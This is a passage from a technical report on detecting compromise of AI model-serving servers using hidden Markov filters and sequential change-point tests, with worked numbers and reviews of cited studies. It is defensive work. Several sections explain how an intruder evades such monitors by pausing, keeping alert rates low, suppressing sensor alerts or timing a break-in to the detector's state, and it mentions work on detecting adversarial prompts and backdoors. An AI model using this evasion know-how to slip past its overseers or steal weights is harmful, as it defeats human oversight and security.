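The two terms are the two ways to be compromised now: the server already was, or it was safe and an intruder has just got in. The second step applies Bayes' rule to the new observation y, with b′ as the prior:

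new b = b′ × P(y | C) / [b′ × P(y | C) + (1 − b′) × P(y | S)]

This is the same as multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. The result is the starting point for the next hour, so the operator doesn't need to keep the old observations to update its belief.

Suppose a safe server becomes compromised with probability 0.001 an hour, and alerts appear in 2% of safe hours and 20% of compromised ones. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.02 = 10, and a quiet hour 0.80 / 0.98 ≈ 0.82. The operator starts certain that the server is safe, then sees an alert, a quiet hour and two more alerts.

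1. In the first hour, the prediction step raises the belief from zero to 0.1%. The alert multiplies the odds by ten, which gives 1.0%.
2. In the second hour, the prediction step raises the belief to 1.1%, and the lack of an alert lowers it to 0.9%.
3. In the third hour, the prediction is 1.0%, and the alert raises it to 9.1%.
4. In the fourth hour, the prediction is 9.2%, and the alert raises it to 50%.

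A quiet hour lowers the estimated probability of compromise only slightly, because 80% of compromised hours are quiet too, so it takes about eleven quiet hours to offset one alert. After a long run of quiet hours, the probability settles at about 0.4% rather than zero, because a new compromise could begin in any hour. An operator could investigate whenever the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, or use a sequential test such as CUSUM, which is designed to detect a change quickly.

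### Reconstructing an incident afterwards

During an incident, the operator mainly wants to know whether the server is compromised now, which the filter estimates from all observations so far. Afterwards, the operator needs to know when the server may have been compromised, for example to decide which customers' prompts the intruder could have read. *Smoothing* revises the estimate for each past hour using later observations.

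In the example, a quiet hour and two alerts followed the first hour. If the server was already compromised in the first hour, the probability of that sequence was 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.032. If the server was still safe, the probability was about 0.00047, allowing for a compromise in one of the later hours. The later observations have a likelihood ratio of about 69. The filter's odds of compromise after the first hour were about 1 to 100, so the smoothed odds are about 0.69 to 1, a probability of 41%.

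| Hour | Observation | Belief at the time (filter) | Belief after all four hours (smoothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert | 1.0% | 41% |
| 2 | Quiet | 0.9% | 45% |
| 3 | Alert | 9.1% | 50% |
| 4 | Alert | 50% | 50% |

An operator who relied on the filter's earlier estimates would treat the prompts from the first hour as almost certainly private, but smoothing shows that the intruder may well have been in the system by then.

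The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the single most probable sequence of states. The example has five possible sequences, because the compromise could have started in any of the four hours or not at all. "Safe throughout" has a probability of 49.7%, "compromised from the first hour" has 40.7%, and the other three total about 10%. The algorithm returns "safe throughout", even though the server is slightly more likely than not to be compromised. One more alert would raise the filter's estimate of the probability of compromise to 91% and change the most likely sequence to "compromised from the first hour". The Viterbi algorithm is useful for writing a consistent timeline of an incident, but the filter is better for deciding whether to shut a server down.

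### Quiet hours and missing hours

If the log for an hour is missing, the operator should predict as usual and skip the reweighting. If the belief is at 50% and the next six hours of data are missing, it rises to 51%. Six quiet hours would have lowered it to 23%, so software that records missing hours as quiet would cut the belief by more than half without any evidence.

The system that Årnes and colleagues built can make this error. It updates its estimate of each host's state once a second and records "no alert" whenever no alert has arrived. None of its six observation types represents a sensor that has stopped working.

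*ClawGuard* (2026), which proposes a monitor for AI agents, points out that monitoring software normally sits inside the same trust boundary as the machine it watches. An intruder who controls the operating system can therefore suppress a sensor's alerts while keeping up its heartbeat, the regular message that shows the sensor is still running. The proposed monitor avoids this by measuring the machine's electromagnetic emissions from outside. In a data centre, the switch and storage logs described earlier are probably a more practical source of outside evidence.

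A gap in the logs can itself be evidence, so the model can include "no data" as a third kind of observation, with its own probability in each state. If gaps occur in 1% of safe hours and 5% of compromised ones, a gap has a likelihood ratio of 5 and would raise the estimated probability of compromise from 50% to about 84%. These rates are hard to estimate because the Sophos figures for wiped logs are shares of incidents, not hours.

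Alerts can also be missing because the attacker completed a whole stage of the attack unnoticed. Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction*, handle this with powers of the transition matrix A, the table of all transition probabilities. The probability of going from state i to state j in two steps is

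A²(i, j) = Σ A(i, k) × A(k, j)

where the sum runs over every state k the system could have passed through. For r steps it is Aʳ(i, j).

This is exact if the operator knows how many steps it missed. When an observation is missing, Tijjani and colleagues' version of the Viterbi algorithm tries every gap length up to a limit and keeps the one that makes the jump most probable. Choosing the gap length this way can make large jumps look more likely than they are. Weighting each gap length by its probability would be safer.

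### Alerts with a common cause

The filter treats observations as independent given the hidden state. This assumption fails when two detectors raise the same false alarms, as in the base-rate example, or when one detector repeats a false alarm from one hour to the next.

Suppose the alert in the third hour of the example came from a faulty software release, and such a fault has a 50% chance of causing another alert an hour later. On a safe server, the probability of an alert in the fourth hour is now 51% instead of 2%. On a compromised server it is 60%, because either the fault or the intruder can cause it. The likelihood ratio of the fourth hour's alert falls from 10 to 1.2, and the belief after four hours is 11% instead of 50%.

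Operators can correct for this by adding the fault to the hidden state. The model then has four states: safe or compromised, each with or without a faulty release. A long run of identical alerts that starts just after a release mostly raises the probability of a fault. A simpler remedy is to count a run of similar alerts as one observation.

Quiet seconds are correlated too, and counting each one as independent evidence can make the estimated probability of a real compromise far too low. In the parameters that Årnes and colleagues give for one host, a second passes without an alert 90% of the time if the host is good and 80% if it is compromised. Each quiet second therefore multiplies the odds of "compromised" against "good" by 0.89, and about 80 of them turn odds of 99 to 1 into odds of 1 to 99. This happens even though the model's transition probabilities make a compromise practically permanent.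 An intruder may simply have paused, so 80 quiet seconds are weak evidence that the host is clean. Longer time steps would reduce the problem.

*PARD-SSM* (Hiremath, Bhekane and Bagawan, 2026) argues that network measurements taken close together are too strongly correlated for a standard hidden Markov model. It adds continuous hidden quantities that describe how traffic changes during each stage of an attack.

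### Attack stages and fleets of servers

The filter works the same way with more than two states. The operator predicts the probability of each state j by multiplying the belief in every previous state i by the transition probability from i to j, then adding up the products. The operator then multiplies each prediction by the probability of the observation in that state and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With N states, this takes about N² multiplications per time step, however long the record is, because the filter merges all histories that end in the same state.

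Modeling an intrusion in stages helps the operator interpret an alert in light of how likely the server was already compromised. Suppose an intruder must gain a foothold on a server before copying the weights, and moves from foothold to copying with probability 0.05 an hour. An egress alert is ten times as likely during copying as at other times. The alert raises the probability of copying to about 20% on a server that already had a 50% probability of a foothold, but only to 0.05% on a server where that probability was 0.1%.

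The model also needs a rule for recovery. Årnes and colleagues let a host's risk decline after a compromise, since otherwise more and more hosts would show the maximum. They also describe an alternative in which hosts can only move to more serious states, but its risk tends towards the maximum under a steady stream of alerts. For a serving stack, it makes more sense to return a server to the safe state when the operator rebuilds it, which the operator can record.

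Fleets are harder to model because their servers are not independent, so a full model needs a probability for every combination of server states. Twenty servers that can each be safe or compromised have about a million combinations, and the transition table has about a trillion entries. Årnes and colleagues modelled 1,016 hosts with four states each. The number of combinations has 612 digits, but treating the hosts as independent reduces the problem to 4,064 probabilities.

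A middle option is to let each server's transition probability depend on the beliefs about its neighbours. Suppose that a server's hourly chance of compromise is 0.1% normally and 2% when a neighbour is compromised. If the belief that the neighbour is compromised is 50%, the server's chance is about 1%, and one alert raises the belief that the server is compromised to about 10%, instead of about 1% at the normal rate. However, this method can count evidence twice, because an alert on server A raises the belief about B, which an hour later raises the belief about A again.

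A *particle filter* tracks a random sample of the combinations instead of listing them all. Each particle is one complete guess about the state of every server. At each time step, the software randomly updates the states in every particle according to the transition probabilities and weights the particle by how well it explains the new observations. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy the guesses that fit the observations and drop those that don't. The estimated probability that a server is compromised is the share of particles in which it is compromised.

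This method handles rare events poorly. With 1,000 particles and an hourly compromise probability of 0.001, about one particle becomes compromised in the first hour. If exactly one does, the first alert gives the correct belief of 1.0%. But there is a 37% chance that none does, and the belief then stays at zero whatever the alert. The usual remedy is to make compromises artificially common in the sample and correct for this in the weights. The software could, for example, move particles to the compromised state with probability 0.1 and give each particle it moves a hundredth of its normal weight.

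Continuous hidden quantities like those in *PARD-SSM* also rule out the exact filter, even for a single network. Two histories that end in the same stage can leave different values of those quantities, so the filter can no longer merge them. Hiremath and colleagues calculate that four stages over 100 time steps produce 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, histories. They approximate the true belief by fitting a simpler distribution instead of using particles.

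They report identifying the attack stage correctly 86.1% of the time on two public data sets, and raising some alerts about eight minutes before the attack begins. An alert before the labelled start of an attack may reflect real preparation, but a false alarm that happens to precede an attack would look the same.

### Learning the probabilities

If an operator has records labeled with the true state at every step, it can learn the model by counting. It estimates the transition probability from safe to compromised by dividing the number of times that change occurred by the number of steps spent in the safe state. It estimates each state's emission distribution by counting how often each observation occurs in that state.

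When the states are unknown, the usual method is the *Baum–Welch algorithm*. It starts with guessed probabilities and uses smoothing to estimate how likely each state was at each step. It then counts transitions and observations as before, but weights each one by those estimates. The weighted counts give new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the model's fit to the data stops improving. Årnes and colleagues note that no method is guaranteed to find the best parameters.

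The algorithm also doesn't identify what its states represent. Wang and Stadler (2024), in *IT Intrusion Detection Using Statistical Learning and Testbed Measurements*, trained a model with six hidden states on unlabelled data. They then needed 100 labelled sequences to choose the best of the 720 ways to match those states to the six actions an attacker could take. An operator with no confirmed compromises doesn't have such sequences. If the system was safe for nearly all of the record, a second hidden state will probably represent something common, such as night-time traffic, because that explains far more of the data than a rare intrusion does.

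A few confirmed compromises give less information about alert rates than the number of compromised hours suggests. Three intrusions of 14 days each provide 1,008 compromised hours, but from only three intruders. If their alert rates were 5%, 15% and 40%, the average would be 20%, but the next intruder's rate could be anywhere in that range or outside it. The table repeats the four-hour example with different assumptions.

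| Assumption | Belief after alert, quiet, alert, alert |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 50% |
| Alerts in 5% of compromised hours instead of 20% | 2.9% |
| Alerts in 40% of compromised hours | 85% |
| Hourly chance of compromise of 0.00001 instead of 0.001 | 1.0% |

The last row is more realistic than the original figures. An hourly compromise probability of 0.001 means a server is compromised about once every six weeks, while 0.00001 gives it about an 8% chance of compromise a year.

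Årnes and colleagues set their model's parameters by hand, and such values can be far from real base rates. Their model gives each uncompromised host a 0.000005 probability of becoming compromised each second. That is about a 35% chance per day, or about 350 of their 1,016 hosts. With such parameters, the model's output can still rank hosts by how suspicious they are, but it should not be used as a probability when deciding on a shutdown.

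An operator will get more reliable estimates by taking each part of the model from the best source available. Its own logs can supply the emission distribution for safe hours, and staged attacks can give a rough one for compromised hours. The transition probability has to come from judgement and industry figures, so it helps to run the filter over a range of plausible values. If the estimated probability of compromise stays above 50% across the whole range, the operator can be much more confident than if it varies from 3% to 85%. These steps don't help if the intruder's behaviour changes during the attack, because a single emission distribution no longer describes it.

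### Results on conventional networks

The experiments by Årnes and colleagues, Wang and Stadler, and Tijjani and colleagues all concern conventional IT networks. None involved a language model, a weights file or a serving stack, so they are evidence about the statistical method but don't show how well it would work for an AI company.

Årnes and colleagues came closest to measuring false alarms. They gave each state a score, from 0 for good to 100 for compromised, and defined a host's risk as the average score weighted by the estimated probability of each state. They first used a recording of a staged attack from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, with 36,635 alerts in just over three hours. The attacker scanned the network, probed for a vulnerable service, broke into three hosts, installed attack software and used the hosts to flood an outside target with traffic. All three hosts reached a risk of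 100 during the break-in and the flood. The initial scan and the installation hardly stood out in the network's total risk.

The total risk is a poor measure for a large fleet. Even with no alerts, each host kept a background risk of 1.09, which adds up to 1,107 for the network. In a fleet of 10,000 servers, one compromised server would raise the total by less than 1%, so an operator should look at the servers individually.

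Årnes and colleagues consider their ranking of alerts successful because only about 10% fell into the highest of five priority bands, but that figure covers only about 1% of the alerts. It excludes the alerts from the final flood, which were 93% of the total, and those from one router, which were another 6%. The researchers state that all the excluded alerts would have received the highest priority.

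They also ran the model on three days of real traffic from the Technical University of Vienna, a period with no known security incidents. About 2.5% of the alerts still fell into the highest band. One host repeatedly reached the maximum risk because a user's harmless behaviour set off Snort, the intrusion detection program that supplied the alerts. The model used the parameters chosen for the first data set, and parameters fitted to the Vienna network might have done better.

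Wang and Stadler's experiment is better evidence that the order of events is informative. They ran 2,000 attacks of two types against an emulated company network, on a testbed at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, and recorded measurements every 30 seconds. They compared hidden Markov models with a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a random forest. An LSTM is a neural network that can retain information from earlier inputs. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and here it was applied to each time step separately. The table gives the accuracy on the first type of attack, using the four most informative measurements.

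| Method | Start time | Attack type | Individual actions | Whole sequence of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, unlabelled training | 99.3% | 100% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Hidden Markov model, labelled training | 99.4% | 99.8% | 92.4% | 38.8% |
| LSTM | 97.8% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Random forest | 99.3% | 76.3% | 45.9% | 0% |

The random forest, which had no memory, identified fewer than half of the attacker's actions, while the hidden Markov model trained on labelled data identified 92%. The LSTM did even better because it can use earlier steps directly, but it can't learn from unlabelled data and needs a separate model for each sequence length. A hidden Markov model can update its estimate after every observation, which an operator would need during an incident. When Wang and Stadler tested it this way with only the best measurement, it identified the current action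 about 80% of the time after six observations.

The high accuracy for the start time partly reflects how easy the test was. Both types of attack began with the same kind of network scan, and a single Snort alert count was enough to date the start correctly in over 99% of cases. More importantly, every ten-step test sequence contained the start of an attack, so the models only had to estimate when it began, and the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate. Wang and Stadler plan to study how ordinary user activity affects accuracy.

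Tijjani and colleagues studied the case where alerts are sparse. Their model, E-HiDNet, uses neural networks to extract patterns from the alerts, then a hidden Markov model to track the attack through five stages, from entry to data theft. They compared its predictions of the next stage with figures that Ghafir and colleagues published in 2019 for a hidden Markov model alone.

| Alerts seen so far | E-HiDNet | Hidden Markov model alone |
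|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 70% | 43.6% |
| 3 | nearly 88% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 98–100% | 93.3% |

The advantage is greatest with two or three alerts, when an early warning would be most valuable. But the comparison is between new results and published ones, so part of the advantage could come from differences in the data. When the researchers cut the training data from 3,700 attack alerts to 361, accuracy fell by only 2 to 9 percentage points.

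The data are also the main reason for caution. Tijjani and colleagues generated all 126,948 alerts artificially, based on the same description of attack stages that the model then had to learn. By their counts, 63% of the alerts belonged to attacks, although they give 40% elsewhere in the paper. Both shares are far higher than in the base-rate example, where fewer than one alert in a hundred was real. The near-perfect results for individual stages include over 57,000 correct classifications of a single stage, but the test set held only about 19,000 alerts, so the results must include training data or count alerts more than once. In a separate test, the model gave slightly different answers when it processed the same five events several times, partly because of random starting values. An operator should remove that randomness before using such a model in an investigation.

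No published study appears to have tested a hidden Markov model on telemetry from an AI serving stack. The nearest work concerns AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a system that detects agents leaking passwords and keys. It plants fake credentials, inspects the model's activations before the model answers, and updates a cumulative leakage score over the conversation. Like a filter, the score combines weak evidence over time, but it covers what an agent reveals in conversation, not the machines that serve the model.

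*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current agent software doesn't keep the record of normal behaviour across many sessions that such models need to detect slow changes. The survey adds that this kind of monitoring can't find a backdoor in the weights before its trigger appears. Until then, every observation of the AI model's behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a filter that relies on these observations would run only its prediction step, as if the data were missing.

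## Detecting the moment of compromise with sequential tests

A filter updates the probability of compromise every hour, but the operator must decide when the evidence is strong enough to declare a compromise. Declaring earlier shortens the detection delay but increases false declarations on safe servers. *Quickest change detection* is the branch of statistics that studies how to minimize the delay at a given rate of false declarations. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field to the statisticians Shewhart and Page, who wanted to detect when a manufacturing process had gone out of control.

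Shewhart's method uses only the latest measurement. The server from the previous section has alerts in 2% of safe hours and 20% of compromised ones. If the operator declared a compromise at every alert, they would catch an intruder after five hours on average. But they would also make a false declaration about every 50 hours on a safe server, or 20 an hour across a fleet of 1,000 safe servers. Rules that add up evidence over many hours take longer to catch an intruder but cause far fewer false declarations.

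### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 Page proposed the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Each hour, the operator adds the logarithm of the new observation's likelihood ratio to a running total. An alert adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and a quiet hour adds ln(0.80 / 0.98) ≈ −0.20. On a compromised server the average change per hour is

D = 0.20 × ln 10 + 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.98) ≈ 0.298

which is the KL divergence between the two emission distributions. On a safe server the total falls by about 0.153 an hour. After 30 safe days it would stand at −110, and an intruder who then broke in would have about 370 hours before it returned to zero. Page's rule avoids this by never letting the total W go below zero:

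new W = max(0, W + ln[P(y | C) / P(y | S)])

The operator declares a compromise when W reaches a threshold b. This is equivalent to totaling the evidence since each hour in which the compromise could have begun, and checking whether the largest total has reached b.

The threshold sets a minimum for the average time between false declarations. On a safe server the likelihood ratio averages 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1, so the product of the ratios since any fixed starting hour also averages 1. Because this product is positive and its average stays at 1, it has at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 10,000. Each time W returns to zero, a new run begins, which lasts at least an hour and has at most that chance of reaching a threshold of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21. This threshold therefore gives an average of at least 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, between false declarations. The true average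 is usually longer, because many runs last more than an hour and W often jumps past the threshold.

After a break-in, W has to climb 9.21 at about 0.298 an hour, which takes about 31 hours. In general, if γ is the required number of hours between false declarations,

detection delay ≈ ln γ / D

This is a first-order approximation, which ignores how far W overshoots the threshold and the time it spends at zero.

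### Shiryaev's rule

CUSUM doesn't require an estimate of how often compromises happen. In the early 1960s, Shiryaev studied the case where the operator knows the hourly probability ρ that a safe server becomes compromised. The operator can then use the hidden Markov filter to compute the probability that the server is already compromised, with a two-state model in which a compromised server never returns to the safe state.

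Shiryaev proved that declaring a compromise as soon as this belief reaches a fixed threshold gives the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false declaration. If the statistical model is right, the operator therefore gains nothing by also considering how fast the belief has risen or how many alerts came in a row. A threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false declaration at or below α.

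The connection with CUSUM is easier to see if the operator divides the odds of compromise by ρ. The result, R, changes each hour according to

new R = (1 + R) / (1 − ρ) × P(y | C) / P(y | S)

Veeravalli and Banerjee also give this formula for the odds themselves, which must be a mistake, since it would make the odds too high by a factor of 1/ρ. If ρ is very small, the factor 1 − ρ hardly matters. Leaving it out gives the *Shiryaev–Roberts* statistic, which does not depend on ρ. It adds the likelihood ratios for all possible starting hours, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. The table shows all three calculations for the four hours in the filter example, with ρ = 0.001.

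| Hour | Observation | CUSUM total | Shiryaev–Roberts statistic | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert | 2.30 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 2 | Quiet | 2.10 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 3 | Alert | 4.40 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 4 | Alert | 6.70 | 1,008 | 50% |

An operator using CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 would not yet declare a compromise. One more alert would bring the total to 9.01, which is still slightly below the threshold.

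A CUSUM threshold of ln 10,000 corresponds roughly to R = 10,000. That gives odds of 10 to 1 (a belief of 91%) if ρ is 0.001, but 1 to 10 (a belief of 9%) if ρ is 0.00001. An operator with only a vague idea of ρ can therefore get very different results from the same belief threshold. Such an operator may do better to choose how often it can tolerate a false declaration and use CUSUM.

### The conditions for optimality

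Without a probability distribution for the time of the break-in, a rule has no single average delay to minimise. In 1971, Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst-case average delay over every possible break-in time and every possible history of observations before it. He showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible worst-case delay as the time between false alarms grows. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

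Both results assume that observations are independent before and after the change, that the operator knows both distributions, and that the change is permanent. Shiryaev's result makes the same assumptions and also assumes the constant hourly probability ρ.

Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, defends Lorden's measure, which some statisticians consider too pessimistic, by pointing out that the other common measures assume the time of the change is independent of what the operator has observed so far. That assumption is doubtful for an intruder who can read the operator's logs and wait until W is at zero. The delay of 31 hours already allows for this, because it is calculated with W starting at zero. Moustakides also warns that simulations with arbitrarily chosen change times favour rules that assume such independence. Staged attacks that start on a fixed schedule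 could mislead an operator in the same way.

Independence between hours is probably the condition that fails most often. Four alerts in a row reach the threshold of ln 10,000, and if alerts are independent, such a run begins on a safe server about once in six million hours. If alerts still occur in 2% of safe hours but half of them are followed by another an hour later, a run of four begins about once in 800 hours. False declarations then occur at least 12 times as often as the guaranteed limit of one per 10,000 hours.

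The operator can correct for this by using the likelihood ratio of each observation given all the earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a proof by Lai that the false-alarm guarantee still holds and that, under further conditions, the delay is still the shortest possible to first order. In the earlier example of a faulty software release, the repeated alert would add only ln 1.2 ≈ 0.2 to W instead of 2.30.

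In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that change-point tests should become central to monitoring deployed language models, and that they need this conditional form. Successive measurements are rarely independent because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and tools feed results back into the conversation. The article is a position paper without experiments.

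### What shortens the delay

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the required time between false declarations. Making that time ten times longer adds 2.30 to the threshold, which adds about eight hours to the delay. The KL divergence has a much larger effect, since doubling it halves the delay. A second detector with the same alert rates, independent of the first, would double the divergence to 0.596 and reduce the delay from 31 hours to about 15. The delay would stay at 31 hours if the second detector only repeated the first one's alerts.

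*Detectability Thresholds for Network Attacks on Static Graphs and Temporal Networks* (2025) draws the same lesson for network intrusions and recommends concentrating on the connections that carry the most information. Delays become very long when the divergence is close to zero. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a stream of measurements shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, a divergence of 0.005. The shift is invisible in a plot, and Shiryaev's rule took about 500 measurements to detect it.

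Their simulations also show that the first-order formula can underestimate the delay. For normally distributed data and Shiryaev's rule, with the probability of a false declaration limited to 0.1%, the formula gives a delay of 13.5 steps, but the simulated delay was 18.6. With a limit of 0.001%, the formula gives 22.6 steps, but the simulated delay was 27.6. The error was about five steps both times, so it matters less when the delay is long.

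### From one server to a fleet

If 1,000 servers each run their own CUSUM with a threshold of ln 10,000, the guaranteed average time between false declarations across the fleet falls from 10,000 hours to ten. To restore the 10,000-hour average, the operator has to limit each server to an average of one false declaration in 10,000,000 hours. This raises the threshold to ln 10,000,000 ≈ 16.1 and the delay, again to first order, to about 54 hours, which is only about 75% longer than for a single server.

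*A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) uses almost the same threshold to monitor the links of an optical network, with one CUSUM per link and an alarm as soon as any CUSUM crosses the threshold. The guarantee holds even if false alerts tend to occur on several servers in the same hour, as long as alerts in different hours are independent.

Whether 54 hours is fast enough depends on how quickly the thief can copy the model. At 5 GB a day, a thief would have copied about 11 GB of a one-terabyte model by then, or 1%, but a thief who can copy the whole model in a day would already have finished.

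An intruder may also compromise several servers at once, none of which has enough alerts to reach the threshold alone. Adding all the servers' log likelihood ratios together works only if more than about a third of the fleet is compromised, because each safe server lowers the sum by 0.153 an hour on average and each compromised one raises it by 0.298. With one compromised server in 1,000, the 999 safe ones would lower the sum by about 153 an hour.

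The operator can instead assume that a small fraction q of the servers changed at the same time, and give each server the score

ln(1 − q + q × eᵁ)

where U is that server's sum of log likelihood ratios since the assumed starting hour. The operator adds the scores of all servers, repeats the calculation for every possible starting hour and keeps the highest total. A safe server can now lower the total only slightly, however negative its own U becomes.

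Suppose q is 1%, and ten of 1,000 servers have just had the sequence of alert, quiet hour, alert, alert. Each has a U of 6.7, far below the individual threshold of 16.1. Their combined score is about 22. Even if the other 990 servers were quiet for all four hours, they would subtract only about 5.5, leaving a total of more than 16. The threshold for this combined total is only 9.21, because the fleet now has one test instead of 1,000. But here the servers do have to be independent of one another, because a faulty release that reaches ten servers at once would produce the same total.

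### When the distribution after the change is unknown

CUSUM needs an assumed alert rate for compromised servers, and if that rate is badly wrong, W may not rise after a break-in. The *generalised likelihood ratio* test estimates the rate from the data. For each possible starting hour, the operator finds the alert rate θ that best fits the observations since then, and computes their log likelihood ratio with that rate:

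G = max over k and θ of Σ ln[P(yᵢ | θ) / P(yᵢ | S)]

The sum runs from the possible starting hour k to the present. For example, if eight of the last 20 hours had alerts, the best-fitting rate is 40%, which gives these hours a score of 18.1, compared with 16.0 when the rate is fixed at 20%.

Because the test fits the rate to the data, it also exaggerates chance patterns. After three alerts in a row, the best-fitting rate is 100%, and the score is 11.7, compared with 6.9 for CUSUM. At a threshold of 9.21, the operator would declare a compromise after these three alerts, whereas CUSUM needs four in a row, so this test needs a somewhat higher threshold. Lorden showed that, for a broad class of distributions, the test is still as fast to first order as a test given the true distribution, when false declarations are very rare.

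The generalised test also takes more computation than CUSUM, because it has to keep every past observation and try every starting hour, while CUSUM keeps only the current value of W. Lai's version tries only the starting hours within a limited window, which can exclude the most recent ones, where the fit is least reliable.

A simpler alternative is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, for example with assumed alert rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. To keep 10,000 hours between false declarations, each needs a threshold of ln 30,000 ≈ 10.3. An intruder who causes alerts in 20% of hours would then go undetected for about 35 hours instead of 31. The extra four hours seem a modest delay to accept for also covering intruders who cause alerts in 10% or 40% of hours.

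These methods assume that the operator measures something the intruder affects. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that a test aimed at one kind of change detects it quickly but may have almost no power against others, while a broad test detects each kind more slowly. An operator worried about both weight theft and hijacked keys should probably run separate tests on egress and account use, and raise the thresholds to account for running two tests.

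### Experiments on language models

Published applications to language models mostly look for changes in the model's behaviour, whatever the cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses that serve a model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. The test requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. It compares the last 24 samples with the 24 before them, and flags a change if the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

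The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 20 months. They could not confirm these changes because providers can change models without announcing it. A test that compares only neighbouring days can also miss a gradual change, which CUSUM with a fixed reference can detect.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to find where a model starts making things up. A version that assumed normally distributed measurements took 41 tokens on average to detect this. A better score for each token cut the delay to 18 tokens, even without adding up evidence over time. Adding up evidence accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement over a simpler linear method. For an operator with limited time, this suggests improving the likelihood ratios before refining the test that combines them.

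Gradual changes take longer to detect. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the risk of a question-answering model rose slowly and passed the allowed level at step 280. The paper's monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and an existing method did so at about step 530. The false-alarm limit was 15%, which is high if each alarm requires shutting down a service.

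*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses CUSUM to find text that an attacker has added to a prompt to manipulate a model. It measures how uncertain the model is about each successive token, standardises the result to Z, and updates the total with

new W = max(0, W + Z − k)

The *slack* k is the amount by which Z must exceed its normal average before W tends to rise. This version needs no likelihood ratios, so an operator could use it for telemetry such as outgoing bytes. The last time W was at zero also estimates where the change began. The main experiments used k = 0, but k = −0.5 gave better results on all six models tested.

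Neither setting would suit a server that the operator monitors for months. Without slack, W doesn't tend to fall under normal conditions. If Z is normally distributed and the threshold is 10, W would reach the threshold after roughly 100 hours on a safe server. With a slack of 0.5, it would take at least e¹⁰ hours on average, or about 22,000. A prompt ends before the difference matters much, but an operator who copied the prompt detector's settings would get a false declaration every few days.

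## Attackers whose behaviour changes over time

In the running example, alerts appear in 20% of compromised hours from the break-in until the operator acts. Real intruders are *non-stationary*, meaning their observable behaviour changes during the attack, so no fixed emission distribution describes it. The service changes too, and the operator can't tell from a shift in the alert rate whether the intruder or the service has changed.

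### Four causes of change

An attack passes through stages, some noisier than others. Suppose an intruder sets off alerts while breaking in and then waits. The alerts raise the filter's estimated probability of compromise to 91%, but about 37 quiet hours bring it back to 1%, although the intruder never left. To prevent this, the operator can give the quiet stage its own emission distribution, or keep every alarm open until someone has investigated it. Stages learned from past attacks may still mislead. Tijjani and colleagues regard a contingency plan as a key feature of advanced attacks, meaning that attackers switch to another attempt if they think the defender can contain the first.

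When an attacker switches to a new tool, the monitoring signals can change abruptly. A rule written for a known tool fires on an unknown one only by accident, so its alerts are about as likely without the attack as with it (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The operator can also be wrong about the attacker's aims. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the 2017 NotPetya attack, which researchers first took for a version of the Petya ransomware. Many organisations responded as they would to ransomware, but the attackers wanted to destroy data, and the mistake delayed an effective response.

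An intruder who knows the detector can also adjust to it on purpose, for example by working more slowly.

The fourth cause is benign drift. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* that the distribution of alerts depends on a service's load and configuration. If a software release raises the alert rate on safe servers from 2% to 10%, the CUSUM from the previous section will flag each of them as compromised about every five days. An intruder could produce exactly the same stream of alerts, in which case no amount of data from that stream can distinguish the two causes. The operator needs another source of evidence, such as the release log or a group of servers that still run the old version.

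### An intruder who raises few alerts

Suppose the intruder raises alerts in 3% of hours, compared with 2% on a safe server. The KL divergence falls from 0.298 to

D = 0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.02) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.98) ≈ 0.0022

The first-order formula then gives a delay of ln 10,000 / 0.0022, or about 173 days, even if the operator has tuned the CUSUM to a rate of 3%.

A CUSUM tuned to an alert rate of 20% does worse. An alert still adds 2.30 to the total W and a quiet hour subtracts 0.20, so W now falls by about 0.13 an hour on average. It spends most of its time at zero and reaches the threshold only when several alerts fall close together. The same is true for any intruder who stays below an alert rate of about 8%.

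| Alert rate in compromised hours | KL divergence per hour | First-order delay, CUSUM tuned to that rate | Average hourly change in W, CUSUM tuned to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.298 | 31 hours | +0.30 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 4.6 days | +0.05 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 24 days | −0.08 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 173 days | −0.13 |

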